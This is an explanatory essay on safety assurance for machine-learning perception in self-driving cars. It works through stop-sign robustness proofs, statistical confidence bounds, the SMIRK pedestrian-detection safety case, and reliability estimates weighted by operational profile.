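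The invented car has a simple fault tree. A digital map lists 98% of stop signs, so the car misses a sign only if the map lacks it and the recogniser also fails. AMLAS allows engineers to demand less of a network when another component provides this kind of backup. If the recogniser fails at 0.5% of stop signs, the probability of missing one is

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. This multiplication needs the side-claim that the recogniser does no worse on signs that the map lacks. A tester doubts it, because most of the missing signs are temporary ones at roadworks, which are more often dirty or crooked. If all the recogniser's failures were at missing signs, it would fail at a quarter of them, and the car would miss one stop sign in 200. The engineers therefore apply the 0.5% limit to the missing signs alone.

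### The formula

Let s(x) be the score for Stop on picture x, and let T(x; θ, b, f) be the picture after fading it by f, multiplying its brightness by b and rotating it by θ. The network is robust at x, written R(x), if

s(T(x; θ, b, f)) ≥ 0.9 for every θ from −5° to 5°, b from 0.8 to 1.2 and f from 0 to 0.3

Let Q be the operational profile of stop signs that the map lacks, as the camera sees them in daylight from 40 metres. The claim is

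Pr[R(x)] ≥ 0.995 for x drawn from Q

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a stricter form of requirement, which he calls a safety contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⟹ G(i, M(i))

meaning that whenever the input meets the assumptions A, the system's output M(i) meets the guarantees G. He doesn't expect anyone to prove this for all inputs to a realistic system, so he replaces it with a minimum probability that the guarantees hold. The stop-sign claim combines both forms. It allows no exceptions within a neighbourhood, but it allows the network to fail at one encounter in 200. A verifier can check a neighbourhood, while the share of encounters has to be estimated from a sample.

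### What 1,000 proofs show

The company picks 1,000 encounters at random from Q, with one picture from each, and leaves these pictures out of training. For each picture, the verifier divides the ranges of θ, b and f into small pieces, works out the lowest and highest value every pixel can take within a piece, and tries to prove the property for all images between those limits. It succeeds for all 1,000 pictures. (This is optimistic, since the tool VeriVis verified less than a third of its test images.)

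Suppose R holds at a share p of all encounters in Q. The probability that it holds at 1,000 independent ones is p multiplied by itself 1,000 times. To find the 95% lower bound, we look for the p at which this probability is 5%:

p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.997

If the true share were below 99.7%, the chance of a perfect result would have been less than 5%. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the network is robust at 99.7% or more of these encounters, which is above the required 99.5%.

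A timeout counts against the network, because it isn't a proof. With one unproved picture in 1,000, the bound would be about 99.53%, which is still just enough, but with two it would be about 99.37% and the claim would fail. The company has to fix the sample size and the pass mark before it starts. If it retrains the network after a failure, it needs a new sample, or it may end up with a network that happens to do well on the old pictures.

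An ordinary test could have produced the same percentage. If the network had scored at least 0.9 for Stop on all 1,000 pictures, the same calculation would show that it does so for at least 99.7% of such signs *as they look today*. With the proofs, the figure still holds even if every sign later fades and every camera tilts, provided the changes stay within the stated ranges.

This kind of proof may not be feasible for a large network. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues recommend adversarial attacks as a fallback when formal evaluation isn't possible, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*. If an attack failed on all 1,000 pictures, the 99.7% would apply only to the share of encounters in which that attack fails, and a better attack might succeed more often.

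### What they don't show

The bound still allows up to three failures in 1,000. If 10,000 cars each pass one unlisted stop sign a day, that could be 30 misread signs a day. The sample may also miss an unusual kind of sign. A kind that accounts for one encounter in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. To support a limit of one failure in a million with the same confidence, the company would need about three million proofs without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one computer almost six years.

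The result also depends on Q. Suppose the company made all its recordings in summer, and snow partly covers the sign in a fifth of winter encounters. The proofs don't cover those signs, so the guaranteed share in winter falls to 0.8 × 99.7%, or about 80%. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as autonomous driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The proofs also don't cover stickers that an attacker puts on a sign.

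Finally, the claim covers only how the network responds to a picture of a sign. To claim that the car will stop, we need separate evidence that the camera will find the sign, that the program in the car computes the same scores as the network the verifier analysed, and that the brakes will work.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a program that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. They followed AMLAS, and believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of it by anyone other than its developers. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under easy conditions: a country road on a clear day, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

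The case has four robustness requirements for pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation the car may meet under these conditions, and it must identify pedestrians irrespective of their upright pose, size and appearance. These requirements state what may vary but not by how much, and they give no tolerance. The numbers are in separate performance requirements. The 93% limit in the table below comes from an example in AMLAS, and the researchers checked by experiment that SMIRK could meet it. The invented company calculated its 0.5% from the harm the car could do.

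| Requirement | Limit | Result in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 2.3% |

In the last result, SMIRK failed the requirement as written and passed only under the looser limit used in the test. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it met all its requirements.

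SMIRK's developers tested robustness by dividing the images into groups, such as running pedestrians, walking pedestrians and children, and comparing the results. SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", and this requirement shows why a tolerance matters. SMIRK has an anomaly detector that rejects objects unlike those in its training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. In the independent tests, switching the detector on raised the number of images, out of about 67,600, in which SMIRK missed the one adult man from 54 to 2,600 (3.8%). For the one adult woman, the number rose only from 74 to 87 (0.1%). The man was a construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers, which may be why the detector rejected him. SMIRK meets the requirement if a miss rate of up to 7% is acceptable for any pedestrian, but not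 if the rates have to be similar.

The independent tests used 208,884 images, but putting that number into the formula for the lower bound would be wrong. The pedestrians in them are three simulated people in 1,848 short scenarios, and successive frames of a scenario look much alike. The researchers also chose the scenarios to cover a grid of speeds, angles and distances, rather than sampling them at random from an operational profile.

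They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The recognition component met its requirements and SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car before the collision.

### Weighting regions by how often inputs fall in them

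Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine robustness with the operational profile in a different way. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells i

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Suppose one cell receives 90% of inputs and has a failure rate of 0.1%, and a second receives the remaining 10% and has a failure rate of 5%. Then λ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%.

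To estimate Opᵢ, they place a smooth bump at every input in a dataset, add up the bumps, and take the height at the centre of the cell. To estimate λᵢ, they try random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers, which requires a correct label for the cell. They make the cells smaller than the gap between classes, so each cell should have only one correct label. They take that label from any labelled example in the cell. If a cell contains no examples, they use the network's own most common answer there. If it contains examples with different labels, they assume the network always fails there.

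A verifier can also give an upper bound on λᵢ. If it proves that the network is right throughout 90% of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly within the cell, λᵢ is at most 10%.

The table shows their results for three artificial datasets, in which each input is a pair of numbers, and for two sets of images.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Plain average of λᵢ | Weighted estimate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
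| Pairs, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Pairs, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Pairs, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes, so λ is higher than the plain average. It is still much lower than the test-set error, almost ten times lower when data are sparse. Zhao and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that these networks are robust. But if the test set represents the operational profile, its error rate estimates the same probability as λ, and the two should be close. The difference may come from the empty cells, where the network's own answer is used as the correct label. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the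 cell counts as free of errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the network's own answers is a strong assumption if it does very badly in some regions.

The upper limit they give for λ in the main example, 0.4899%, also needs care, as it is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives the published limit only if 0.000004, the figure they list as the variance, is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

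The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so the researchers couldn't check every cell for images. They compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided up that smaller space and checked only the most probable cells, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for photographs. At the reported times per cell, checking them one after another would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. The researchers give no upper limit for either set of images.

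A change in the operational profile affects only the method's weights, which can be estimated without labelled data. In the two-cell example, if half of all inputs start to fall in the worse cell, λ rises from 0.59% to 2.55%, and nobody has to test the network again to calculate this. The invented company, by contrast, would have to draw a new sample of stop signs and repeat its proofs. But new weights help only if someone has already evaluated the cells where the new inputs fall. If snow-covered signs fall in cells with no labelled examples, the estimate for those cells again depends on the network's own answers.
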